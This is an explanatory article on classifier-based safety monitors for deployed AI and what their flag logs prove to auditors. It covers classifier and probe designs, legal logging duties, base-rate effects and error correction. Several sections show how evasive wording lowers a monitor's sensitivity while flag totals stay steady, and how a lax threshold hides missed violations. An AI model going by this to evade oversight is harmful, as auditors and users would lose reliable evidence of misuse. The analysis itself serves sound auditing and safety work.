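# Classifier-based monitors as evidence of compliance in deployed AI

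## What is a classifier-based monitor?

A classifier-based monitor is a program that checks whether what users send to a deployed AI system, or what the system sends back, breaks a rule. It uses a classifier, a learned model that scores how well a text or image fits a category such as "help with making a weapon". When the score is high enough, the monitor records a flag and may also block the request. AI companies run these monitors mainly to stop misuse, but they also keep the flags, blocks and counts as a compliance record, which they can show to a regulator, customer or auditor as evidence that they followed the rule.

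Suppose a company sells a chat assistant and has promised that it will not help anyone write malicious software. An auditor asks how well the company kept that promise in June. The company provides a log of several million requests, of which a few dozen were flagged, and the system blocked all of those. Users may rarely have asked for malicious software, or they may have asked often in wording that the classifier missed. An engineer may also have made the monitor less strict in May after complaints from programmers who pay for the assistant. The log would look much the same in each case. To tell which explanation is right, the auditor has to know how the system handles a request from the time the user sends it until it is logged.

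### The path of one request

When a user pastes code into an assistant and asks for a change, in many systems an input classifier turns the prompt into a single number before the main model (the one that writes the answers) runs. The monitor compares this score with a threshold. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form of the rule, in which the system blocks a prompt P and returns a fixed message if the score s(P) is greater than the threshold τ, and otherwise passes P to the main model. The score can be wrong because the classifier learned from examples unlike this prompt. The prompt alone may also show no sign of harm, since the same code could come from an attacker or from the person defending the machine.

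If the main model answers, an output classifier scores the answer. Older designs gave the classifier only the answer, but some answers look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange" classifier that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to address this. It receives the prompt and answer together and scores them again after each small batch of tokens (word fragments) as the answer appears. When human testers attacked both versions, the exchange classifier had about half the rate of serious breaches per attempt, though its figure rests on only two breaches.

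Developers have to choose a threshold for the classifier, and a higher one stops fewer harmless requests but lets more violations through. In several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of missed violations and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. Both teams therefore tuned for few flags on ordinary traffic, and an auditor should expect this tuning to explain part of the low number of flags in a log.

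Developers also rewrite the rules that a classifier learns, which can change how many requests it stops even if users behave the same way. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with a biology classifier that stopped almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, the classifier stopped about 85% fewer biology requests in testing.

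When a score passes the threshold, the system may record the flag and let the answer through, block it, or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fallback for requests stopped by the cybersecurity classifiers, which are set by design to stop some probably harmless requests too. The user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then either blocks it or resumes. Accounts that reach certain risk levels may later go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human. This stage can fail in ordinary ways, such as when a block works in the app but not in the API, or when nobody gets to the review queue.

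Last, the system writes a log entry with the request, the decision and the action taken. If it logs only flagged requests, an empty log for a month could mean either that there was nothing to flag or that the monitor was switched off.

### Designs in current use

The simplest design is a small language model further trained on labelled examples. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for the games platform Roblox. The team trained an open model with eight billion parameters on more than 384,000 examples to check both prompts and answers. Other language models labelled the examples that the team generated. The team used GPT-4o as the reference for those labels, but judged against human experts' labels, GPT-4o missed about one in ten violations and flagged about 9% of harmless items. A classifier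 learns the rule as its labellers applied it, so it probably learns some of their errors too.

Most classifiers of this type use a fixed list of categories. The Roblox model also accepts descriptions of new categories at run time, because rules differ between services. For instance, a service for adults may allow talk about dating that a service for children forbids.

A general language model can also act as a judge. The deployer writes the policy into the prompt, adds the conversation and asks for a verdict. OpenAI trained an open model, gpt-oss-safeguard, to do this, and its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says deployers can supply their own policy. A company can then change its rule quickly without retraining the model, so flags from different weeks may be based on different rules. OpenAI's technical report on the model says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled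 examples can still do better, and that the judge can be slow and take a lot of compute. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

A judge usually returns only yes or no, so the deployer has no threshold to adjust. Zhang and colleagues get a numerical score by prompting the judge for a grade from 0 to 9 and averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

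Activation probes need far less computation than separate classifiers. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. The simplest probe computes p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the activations, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of its Gemini models.

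Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A few harmful lines in a long document barely change a score averaged over all tokens, so the researchers built probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead. A probe is also specific to one main model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, so a company that upgrades its main model also gets a new probe, and the old probe's accuracy figures do not apply to it.

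Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described cascades, in which a first filter that uses little compute checks all traffic and a slower second step reviews what the filter flags. In Anthropic's system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make fairly different errors.

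The first tier of OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 detects only whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. The second tier, a "safety reasoner", classifies the answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk answers. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. Their monitor passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

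The saving limits what a reader can learn from the log, because a second-stage reviewer can correct the first filter's false alarms but never receives the violations that the filter let through. In Anthropic's system, roughly 94.5% of traffic passed on the probe's score alone.

### Refusal training and later review

The main model is itself trained to refuse forbidden requests. Kramár and colleagues say a monitor is added because current training does not make refusals robust enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal scores for the model without its monitors. OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail on the same request.

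If the main model refuses a request to write malware, an input classifier may still flag the prompt, but an output classifier has nothing to flag because the answer contains nothing forbidden. Two companies with the same users could therefore report very different numbers of flags if one monitors prompts and the other monitors answers.

Real-time blocking has to happen within moments and is mostly based on one conversation, but companies also review stored traffic. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across conversations, and the consequences for an account range from extra monitoring to a ban. Anthropic includes retroactive analysis of misuse among Fable 5's safeguards. Later review can't stop the original answer, but it can find misuse that was missed and correct the count for June after the month ends, provided the company kept unflagged traffic as well as flagged traffic.

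### The error terms

Six terms describe how a monitor errs, and they differ in what somebody has to do to measure them.

| Term | Meaning | What measuring it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Miss (false negative) | A real violation that the monitor does not flag | A search through unflagged items, or a test with known violations |
| False alarm (false positive) | A harmless item that the monitor flags | A second look at the flags |
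| Sensitivity (recall) | The share of real violations that the monitor flags | A set of known violations |
| Specificity | The share of harmless items that the monitor leaves unflagged | A set of known harmless items |
| Precision | The share of flags that are real violations | A second look at a sample of flags |
| Prevalence | The share of all traffic that really breaks the rule | A careful check of a random sample of all traffic |

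A monitor's precision depends on its sensitivity and specificity on a particular kind of traffic, and on prevalence, which is a property of the users. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a sensitivity of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on expert-validated cases chosen to be hard. In cybersecurity, sensitivity was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on answers, both below the overall 80.6%, presumably because one check can catch a violation that the other misses.

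The share of traffic flagged, which is usually the easiest number for a company to obtain, is not one of the six. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in "shadow" on real Claude traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Running in shadow ordinarily means that a monitor scores live requests without acting on them. Anthropic's public summary describes the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless, and someone would have to read those queries to check.

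### Three claims a record might support

The company with the June log could be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

A monitor's log may be offered as evidence that the monitor was running, which doesn't depend on how accurate the classifier is. To check this, the auditor wants an entry for every request, flagged or not, with no unexplained gaps, and some assurance that nobody edited the log afterwards.

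The claim may instead be that the company acted on what the classifier flagged. The auditor can test that by matching each flag to a block, a fallback or a review, and by resubmitting a few flagged requests to see whether the block takes effect. A company with a poor classifier could still pass, because the test doesn't measure how accurately the classifier flags requests.

However, the company promised that the assistant would not help anyone write malicious software, and the log supports that promise only if it shows that violations were rare. The flags alone can't show this, because a missed violation leaves the same log entry as a harmless request. The auditor needs to know what share of real violations the monitor would have caught with June's traffic and threshold, including violations by users who were trying to evade detection.

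## What do laws and standards ask monitoring records to show?

Laws and standards differ in what they require a company to prove with its monitoring records. Some require only that the system logged events. Others require someone to watch the system, or require the system to achieve a result, such as a pass rate on a test. A few require the company to measure and publish how often its monitor is wrong. A monitor that misses most violations can still satisfy a logging requirement, so it matters which requirement the company kept the record to meet.

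*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), which turns the law into a checklist, makes a similar division. It sorts checks into controls, which cover documents, procedures and governance, and testing, which measures how a system behaves. It classes an audit trail as a control, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system) and drift detection as tests. According to the paper, controls establish accountability and traceability, while testing provides the empirical evidence.

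### Proof that events were logged

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest logging duty, which applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and migration, and AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. A general chat assistant will often fall outside both categories, but a tool that uses the same model to rank job applicants is high-risk.

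The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law moved the start date for the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for Annex I products is 2 August 2028. Many guides and papers still give August 2026, so a company's compliance plan may well do so too.

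In the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider (who develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (who uses it) need for their own monitoring. The article sets no accuracy standard for the logs or the monitoring. For example, a recruitment tool whose classifier is meant to catch instructions to reject older applicants, but misses nine in ten, can still meet Article 12 if it records the required events.

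Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, for example matching faces in a crowd against a list. The log must at least contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The system doesn't have to store inputs that produce no match, so if it fails to recognise someone on the list, the minimum log contains no image that an auditor could use to discover the failure. Similarly, an auditor can't find the requests a monitor missed if its log keeps only flagged requests.

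The article may be more useful for ruling out the possibility that an engineer loosened the monitor in May, which would also explain the June log. It requires logs to help identify a "substantial modification". The Act's definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers a change that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system and that affects whether the system meets the requirements, or that alters its intended purpose. Raising a safety classifier's threshold could plausibly count, but probably not if the provider had included threshold changes in its original plans.

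Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 puts a matching duty on providers. In many cases, a company could therefore delete its June log in January, before an auditor arrives in spring. The deployer's duty also covers only logs "under their control", and a deployer that rents a system over the internet may hold only a small part of the record.

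According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the full text, contains a new power for the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor, to order a company to retain the data needed to assess compliance. An order can't recover logs already deleted. The power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can also demand access to the AI system and appoint outside auditors. If the concern is that a monitor might be missing violations, I expect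 access to matter more than retention, because an auditor with access can send test violations through the system.

Article 12 contains nothing about protecting logs from later editing. Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs in their checklist, but they take that item from an audit manual by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors.

### Proof that someone monitored

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes, so the quality of the monitoring depends heavily on those instructions. For example, if the provider instructs an employer to check a dashboard every week, and the dashboard counts only flags, an employer who does so has probably met the requirement even though nobody has searched the unflagged items.

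If this monitoring gives a deployer reason to think that the system presents a risk, the deployer must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The Act treats financial institutions as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in financial services law, under which banks already monitor transactions.

Incident reports also depend on what the monitor catches. Under Article 73, in Osborne Clarke's text, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for some of the gravest cases. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) put a draft form for these reports out for comment. A company whose monitor misses most violations may become aware of an incident late or never, so the deadline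 may start late or not at all. A year without incident reports, like a month without flags, could therefore mean either that nothing happened or that the monitor missed it.

As proof that a person exercised oversight, IAPP wants a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It does not accept the organisational chart that many teams offer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual system logs are also insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. These logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This applies fairly directly to monitors, since a log entry showing that the system sent a flag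 to human review does not show that a human read it.

Some American states are turning to outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. Independent audits make it harder for a company to overstate how well its monitoring works. But an audit's value as evidence about a monitor depends on whether the auditor must measure how many violations the monitor catches or only confirm that the company followed its own procedures. A registry helps customers find out who the auditor is but does not settle which of these the auditor must do.

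### Proof of a result

Article 72 of the AI Act covers monitoring after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must actively collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the Act's technical requirements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists those requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and record-keeping. A provider that only stored logs and never checked performance would have trouble complying with Article 72.

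However, the article does not set a minimum level of performance or a method for measuring it. The amended law also gives providers less binding detail than the original would have. Osborne Clarke's redline shows that the Commission was originally due to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of what the plan must contain. The new text calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

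For most uses in Annex III, the provider also judges the evidence itself. Biometric systems can require an outside assessor, but for the other categories the Act prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and test data later, but customers will ordinarily start using a system before anyone independent has checked the provider's claim that it works.

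Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, found that a company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model may not be able to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate the tool's compliance, even though it is responsible for that compliance. The same must often be true of monitors. A company that relies on its supplier's built-in classifier can report how many requests the classifier stopped, but only the supplier knows the threshold and the test results.

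The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) addresses suppliers of this kind. Its safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, commits signatories to monitoring after release. It lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs among the safeguards they might use, and expects safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Logs of ordinary traffic can't prove this robustness, so a developer has to attack its own system or let others do so. The Code gives no figure for how often an attack may succeed.

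China sets numerical pass rates for generative AI services in TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee that was later developed into the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. Under TC260-003, a provider compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 at random, and the service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. The provider checks the answers using human reviewers, keywords and a classification model. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a similar sample that it should answer.

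The refusal tests come close to setting a minimum sensitivity and specificity of 95% each, but for the whole service rather than the monitor alone. A pass shows that the service usually responded appropriately to known questions. A service can still pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. Because of sampling error, a service that scores exactly 90% on such a sample might have a true rate of acceptable answers between about 88% and 92% over similar questions.

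The larger limitation is that the provider can write the questions itself and tune the service until it passes. A fixed set of questions also doesn't reproduce the way real users who want a forbidden answer will reword their request after a refusal. When a classifier marks the answers, any bad answers it misses count as acceptable and raise the pass rate. A provider that used a similar classifier as its live monitor could then pass partly because both classifiers miss the same bad answers.

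### Proof of the detector's error rate

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, contains the most direct duty to report errors. Article 15 requires regular public reports on content moderation. If a company uses automated moderation, the report must describe the automated means and their purposes, and must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The duty may not apply to a company that only sells a chat assistant, but it shows that a law can require this kind of reporting.

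A duty to report a classifier's error rate usually requires human work that a logging duty does not. A system can log its own actions, but to measure the error rate, people have to judge a sample of the classifier's decisions again, and they need a clear rule and enough time to do it.

The term "rate of error" is ambiguous. A platform might count only the removals it reversed after users appealed. Suppose its classifier removes 10,000 posts in a month and the platform restores 500 of them on appeal. The platform would report an error rate of 5%, even if the classifier also missed 40,000 posts that broke the rules. Even if every other removal was correct, the classifier would have caught 9,500 of 49,500 violations, a sensitivity of about 19%.

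Appeals are also a poor count of false alarms, because many users won't bother to appeal. To report misses, a platform would have to search a random sample of the posts it left up, which takes much more work when violations are rare. The Commission has since prescribed common templates for these reports, with data collection from July 2025. The templates should make the figures easier to compare, but two platforms that report the same error rate may still have very different detectors if one measured it on appeals and the other on a random sample.

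The AI Act also requires disclosure. Under its Article 15, the instructions for a high-risk system must declare its level of accuracy and the metrics used. For the recruitment tool, that accuracy is how well it ranks applicants. A classifier that watches for forbidden instructions is a different component with different errors, and the declared figure may not measure them. Readers of the instructions should check which component the figure describes.

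### What the standards bodies offer so far

A company that wants more certainty than the statutes provide would normally turn to a technical standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. In 2025, Buscemi and colleagues described work on these standards as still under way.

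Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission proposed tying the start date of the high-risk duties to a decision that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and the Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates. If the standards are late, companies and the authorities that inspect them will have to decide for themselves what an adequate log or monitoring plan contains.

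ISO and IEC have a project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A shared format would make logs easier to compare and check for gaps. However, an international standard does not by itself create the European presumption of conformity, and better logging would not measure the monitor's sensitivity.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, is the fullest official account of monitoring practice more broadly. It reports on work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and imposes no duties. The Center held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the material from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring.

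Compliance, one of the six categories, is defined as measuring whether parts of a system adhere to laws, standards and guidelines. Detecting misuse belongs to another category, security, but the monitor in the June example does both. Participants commented on compliance less than on most of the other categories, and those who discussed it were mainly unsure what to monitor for and less concerned with how. Participants said that many organisations do not track violations of their own terms of service, even for models that customers could adapt to produce images of child sexual abuse.

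Across all six categories, Rao and colleagues found that validated methods were only beginning to appear, and that practitioners lacked trusted standards for choosing methods and tools. One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" These findings draw on papers released by June 2025 and workshops that nobody recorded, so they are evidence of what practitioners believe and don't measure any monitor's accuracy. But many participants build, deploy and evaluate such systems, and I find it telling that they didn't point to an accepted way to check them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

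The most serious technical problem in the document is the shortage of ground truth, meaning items whose correct label somebody has established independently. After deployment, such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. A company can keep a log for six months without them, but it needs them to calculate an error rate under the Digital Services Act and to show under Article 72 that a system still performs as it did when it went on sale.

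## What does a low number of flags prove?

A low number of flags can mislead even if the monitor catches most violations. When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, so the total mainly reflects how often the monitor flags harmless conversations.

### Ten million conversations

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a month and 1,000 of them break the rule, a prevalence of 0.01%. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 900 of the violations and misses 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations, which adds 9,999 false alarms. The log therefore contains 10,899 flags, roughly one for every 900 conversations, and precision is about 8%.

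These assumptions are fairly realistic. Cunningham and colleagues reported a 0.05% flag rate on Claude traffic, which implies a specificity there of about 99.95% or better, since false alarms can't outnumber flags. For prevalence, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those messages break no rule, but they are also a rare category that a classifier has to find. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

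The general formula for precision is:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The table below keeps the monitor and the 10 million conversations the same and changes only the number of real violations.

| Real violations | Violations flagged | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% |
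| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 18,990 | 47.4% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 99,900 | 90.1% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same 47.4% for a defence with these error rates when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack.

With a specificity of 99.9%, a monitor would raise 10,000 flags in 10 million conversations even if every user behaved perfectly. A fall in violations from 1,000 to 100 lowers the total number of flags by only 7%. The total is therefore a poor measure of how users behaved, but it is a useful check on the monitor. An empty log would show that the monitor was not running normally with that specificity.

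The same check applies to the June log from the malicious-software example, which had a few dozen flags in several million requests. A monitor with 99.9% specificity would have raised several thousand false alarms on that traffic. The company may have set a much higher threshold, which reduces false alarms but usually lowers sensitivity too. Staff may have removed false alarms before counting, or the monitor may have checked only part of the traffic. The auditor needs to know which of these happened before treating the low number as evidence of compliance.

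### The same detector on different traffic

A detector's precision can change enormously when the traffic changes, though companies often quote it as if it were a fixed property of the detector. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this with a rule that looks for economic announcements in stock-index futures prices. Official calendars showed which detections were real. On one set of dates, every candidate was a real announcement, so no detections were false. On a second set, 82% of candidates were real, and 9% of detections were false. On a third, only about 10% of candidates were real, and 81.7% of detections were false.

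The average precision from the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% for the third, but the measured precision was 18.3%. The formula above, with the third set's own prevalence, predicted 17.7%. The formula doesn't depend on what the detector looks for, so it also applies to chat monitors. This detector worked on futures prices, though, and it flagged about 36% of the dates with no announcement, which would be far too many for a chat monitor.

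Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in a setting closer to AI monitoring. The detectors they studied read records of an AI agent's tool use and flag sessions in which an attacker took control of the agent. In the published evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They calculated how their own detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions were attacks. One detector scored an attacked session higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time, but at a threshold fixed on the training data, its precision at that 2% rate would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

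That detector's precision also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions were deliberately confusing. These sessions were synthetic, so real traffic could give different figures. The monitor in the example above has about the same precision at a prevalence 200 times lower, but only because its assumed specificity is much higher.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with sensitivity, because misuse is much rarer in real use than in benchmarks.

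### The evidence in an unflagged conversation

In the example, the odds that a randomly chosen conversation is a violation are about 1 to 10,000 before anyone looks at the log. If the monitor did not flag it, those odds change by a factor of (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, this factor is 0.1 / 0.999, so the odds fall about tenfold, to roughly 1 to 100,000.

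Now suppose the conversation comes from a user who words requests carefully enough that the monitor catches only 45% of their violations. The multiplier is then 0.55 / 0.999, and the odds of a violation fall by less than half, to about 1 to 18,000. The absence of a flag is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance for users who try hardest to avoid one.

Both results still look reassuring, but mostly because violations were rare to begin with. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a site with a million audit records a day, of which 20 came from break-ins. A record that raised no alarm would almost always be harmless, whatever the detection rate. Similarly, a chat monitor that was switched off would flag nothing, and that would be correct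 for 99.99% of the 10 million conversations.

Axelsson was not concerned by this, which is reasonable for a security officer deciding whether to worry about a particular record. An auditor who wants to know how many violations occurred has more reason to worry, because a monitor can classify 99.99% of conversations correctly and still catch no violations.

His main concern was false alarms. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, the software could raise a false alarm on at most about one record in 100,000, even if it caught every break-in. He expected an officer who received mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm. In the chat example, about 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms.

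A low number of flags is stronger evidence of compliance if staff read every flag in a month and find no real violations. If the monitor had a 90% chance of flagging each violation, independently of the others, it would have only a 1% chance of missing both of two violations, so there was probably at most one. With a sensitivity of 45%, it would have about a 5% chance of missing five in a row. Even with a sensitivity of 20%, more than about 13 violations would be unlikely. On this reasoning, a fairly poor monitor could still give good evidence that violations were few.

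However, the calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If one user finds wording that gets past the classifier and repeats it 5,000 times, or posts it on a forum, the monitor may miss all 5,000 violations for the same reason. The absence of confirmed violations is then about as informative as a single miss. How much an auditor can infer from a month with no confirmed violations therefore depends heavily on whether violations come from many unconnected users or from a few who share a working method.

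### Correcting the count for known errors

Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the method, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the fact that flags come from both violations and harmless items:

flag rate = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

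Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers.

In the chat example, the flag rate is 10,899 in 10 million, or 0.10899%. The numerator is 0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.0000899, and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.899. Dividing them gives 0.0001, or 1,000 violations, which is correct.

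But if the specificity was really 99.89%, false alarms alone would account for about 11,000 flags, more than the log contains. The corrected estimate would be about minus 112 violations, so the same 10,899 flags would imply that there were none. If the specificity was 99.91%, the estimate would be about 2,100. An error of 0.01 percentage points in specificity can therefore eliminate the estimated violations or double them. An error in sensitivity matters much less here, since a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to about 1,125.

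The correction is fragile because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, a flag rate of 0.109% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. To measure specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point with 95% confidence, a company would need to test the monitor on about 380,000 conversations known to be harmless. Even then, the estimated number of violations would range from zero to about 2,100. To estimate violations to within 100 either way, the company would need about 47 million such conversations, equal to almost five months of traffic.

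A negative estimate at least shows that the assumed error rates don't fit the flags. Some analysts replace it with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when estimating how often pairs of review comments make similar points. In a compliance report, this would be risky, because "zero violations" could result merely from assuming too low a specificity.

The worked example from Edwards and colleagues has the same problem on a smaller scale. In a survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. After correction, the estimate fell to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with an infection rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%. The specificity estimate came from only 32 people without the infection.

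Corrected figures for language models can be just as imprecise. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the correction to estimate how often 17 models agreed with authoritarian statements in written answers. The estimate for one model was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

The error rates also have to come from the same setting as the flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined a model that graded biology answers. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, the corrected results could favor the worse one with high confidence. A company would take a similar risk if it replaced the model behind its assistant and kept using the monitor's old error rates.

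The company can estimate violations more easily if it can read some of the flags. Suppose staff choose 1,000 flags at random and find that 83 are real violations. They can estimate that about 900 of the 10,899 flags are real, then divide by the sensitivity of 90% to get 1,000 violations. The margin of error from sampling is about 20% either way, and staff don't need to know the specificity. But the estimate still depends on sensitivity, which users lower when they evade the monitor.

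### Evasion within a steady total

An overall sensitivity of 90% can be an average over very different users. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 violations are ordinary and the monitor catches 95% of them, while the other 100 are evasive and it catches 45%. The monitor then flags 855 ordinary violations and 45 evasive ones, for the same total of 900. The 45% is an assumption, and real evasion may work better or worse.

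In the next month there are again 1,000 violations, but more users have learned how to evade, and 400 of the violations are evasive.

| | First month | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violations | 900 | 600 |
| Evasive violations | 100 | 400 |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 750 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 250 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total flags | 10,899 | 10,749 |

The monitor now misses two and a half times as many violations, but total flags have fallen by only 1.4%, or 150. Monthly totals can easily differ by that much by chance, so nobody looking at a chart of them would have a reason to investigate.

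Reading the flags doesn't solve this problem and may make the record look better. Staff who read every flag would find 750 real violations instead of 900. If they still believed that sensitivity was 90%, they would estimate 833 violations in total, down from 1,000, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the same figure. The company could report in good faith that misuse was falling when it had stayed the same and users had become better at hiding it.

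If flags fall after users learn about a monitor, users may have been deterred, or they may be rewording their requests to avoid detection. To tell which, the company needs evidence other than the flags, such as a check of a random sample of unflagged traffic.

### An ordering agent whose gate flagged nothing

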